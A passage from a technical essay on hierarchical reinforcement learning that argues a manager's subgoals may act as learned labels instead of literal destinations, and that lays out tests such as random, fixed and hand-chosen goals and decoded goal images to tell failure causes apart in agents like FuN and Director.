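Suppose the manager issues the displacement (5, 0) and the ant always moves by (3, 4) instead. The cosine between the two displacements is 0.6, and the ant ends up 4.5 units from its subgoal. But if the worker turns every displacement by the same angle, the manager can compensate by issuing (5, 0) when the ant should move by (3, 4), and (3, −4) when the ant should move by (5, 0). The intrinsic reward stays low, but the manager can still send the ant wherever the task requires.

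The paper's bound on sub-optimality relies on this reading, because the bound depends on which behaviours the subgoals trigger, not on whether the results match the vectors.

This reading works only if the worker responds consistently. If the subgoal (5, 0) sometimes sends the ant north and sometimes south from the same place, it is useless as a label. Different subgoals also have to trigger different behaviours, because the manager can't steer a worker that always walks east, even though that worker is consistent. And those behaviours have to include the ones that are useful for the task.

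The manager also has to learn from the results of the subgoals it issued. The managers in HIRO and Director do this, so they can learn what each subgoal does. FuN's update works only if a consistent error in direction is below 90 degrees, because a larger error makes it turn the goal the wrong way. Hindsight relabelling replaces a missed subgoal with the state the worker reached, so the record no longer shows which subgoal triggered the behaviour. *Strict Subgoal Execution* gives a missed subgoal zero return, even if it triggered useful behaviour.

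Finally, each label has to keep producing the same movement long enough for the manager to learn it. The worker's training keeps changing that movement by correcting the worker's misses. If the ant learns to move by (5, 0) when told to, a manager that has been using (5, 0) to send it elsewhere has to learn a new label for that other movement.

Some published behaviour fits the label reading. On Humanoid Walk, Director's manager repeatedly set a goal that decoded to a stretched-out pose with open arms, and the worker responded with energetic forward jumps. In *S3*, the subgoals in Ant Push were scattered and crossed over each other, while the ant's paths followed a smooth arc around the left of the block. Srivastava and Jerath attribute the scatter to the manager repeatedly changing its plan. It could also mean that the ant's path depended little on the exact position of each subgoal. They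 didn't run a test to distinguish the two explanations.

The agent is harder to interpret if its subgoals are labels rather than destinations. A person can predict what the agent will do next from a subgoal that describes a destination. If (5, 0) means "move by (3, 4)", the person first has to learn what each subgoal means by watching what follows it. Hafner and colleagues suggest that decoded goals could help people audit failures or intervene before one happens, but that works only if the goals correspond reliably to what the worker does.

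### Tests that tell the cases apart

Each episode can be plotted as a point, with the average cosine between goals and movements on one axis and task return on the other. The plot shows how often the worker follows its goals while the agent fails. For target-state goals, the distance from the subgoal can replace the cosine. The plot needs a baseline. If the ant almost always walks east and the manager's goals almost always point east, the cosine will be high even if the worker ignores its goals. Pairing the same movements with goals from other episodes shows how much agreement would occur anyway.

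Two more tests replace the manager. Giving the worker random goals, or goals from other episodes, shows whether the manager's choices matter. Giving it goals that a person has chosen for the task shows whether it can succeed with good instructions, much as *SCOPE* did with its fixed sequence. The table lists the expected results.

| Cause | Agreement with goals | Return with random goals | Return with good hand-chosen goals |
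|---|---|---|---|
| The manager chooses the wrong directions | High | Stays low | Rises |
| The latent space omits something the task needs | High | Stays low | Stays low, unless a fixed route works |
| The worker can't reach its subgoals | Low | Stays low | Rises if the new goals are easier |
| The worker solves the task alone | No higher than the baseline | Barely falls | Barely changes |
| The subgoals work as labels | Low, but the misses are consistent | Falls sharply | Falls if the person takes the labels literally |

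Changing a variable in the observation can show whether the encoder omits it. Nachum and colleagues did this in the block-pushing corridor by altering the coordinates of either the ant or the block and plotting how the latent state changed. In an image version of Ant Push, the equivalent test would be to move only the block in the image. If the latent state stayed the same, no goal could specify where the block should go.

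Holding one goal fixed shows whether the worker responds to goals at all. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded goals the manager issued during play. They then gave the worker one of these goals for a whole episode and averaged the frames to map where the submarine went. Different goals kept it in different parts of the sea, and one made it swim up for air. In the water maze, they held random goals fixed for 200 steps, and the agent took different paths.

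This is good evidence that the goals FuN's worker received affected its behavior. It doesn't show that the manager chose good goals, or that the latent state moved in the direction of each one. Holding the goal constant also differs somewhat from normal play, because the worker acts on the sum of recent goals. That sum is longest when the goals all point the same way, so the worker's choices under a fixed goal may be more extreme than usual.

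To see what a goal refers to, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched each game for the later frame whose latent state lay closest to the goal's direction. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the goals often pointed towards the same few frames. Two of these showed the agent near the ladder and the key, which other researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. The search covers only places the agent visited, so it can't identify a goal that the worker never came close to.

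Decoding Director's goals into images avoids this problem, because it works even for goals the worker never reaches. Comparing a decoded image with the camera's view a few steps later can show whether the worker did what the goal depicts, but some differences are harmless. In a task where the agent collects balloons, the worker reached the right balloons even when the wall textures differed from those in the decoded goals. An image can also omit part of the goal. Director's goals for a walking robot decode to a forward-leaning pose, but the latent vector probably also specifies a high speed, which a still image can't show.
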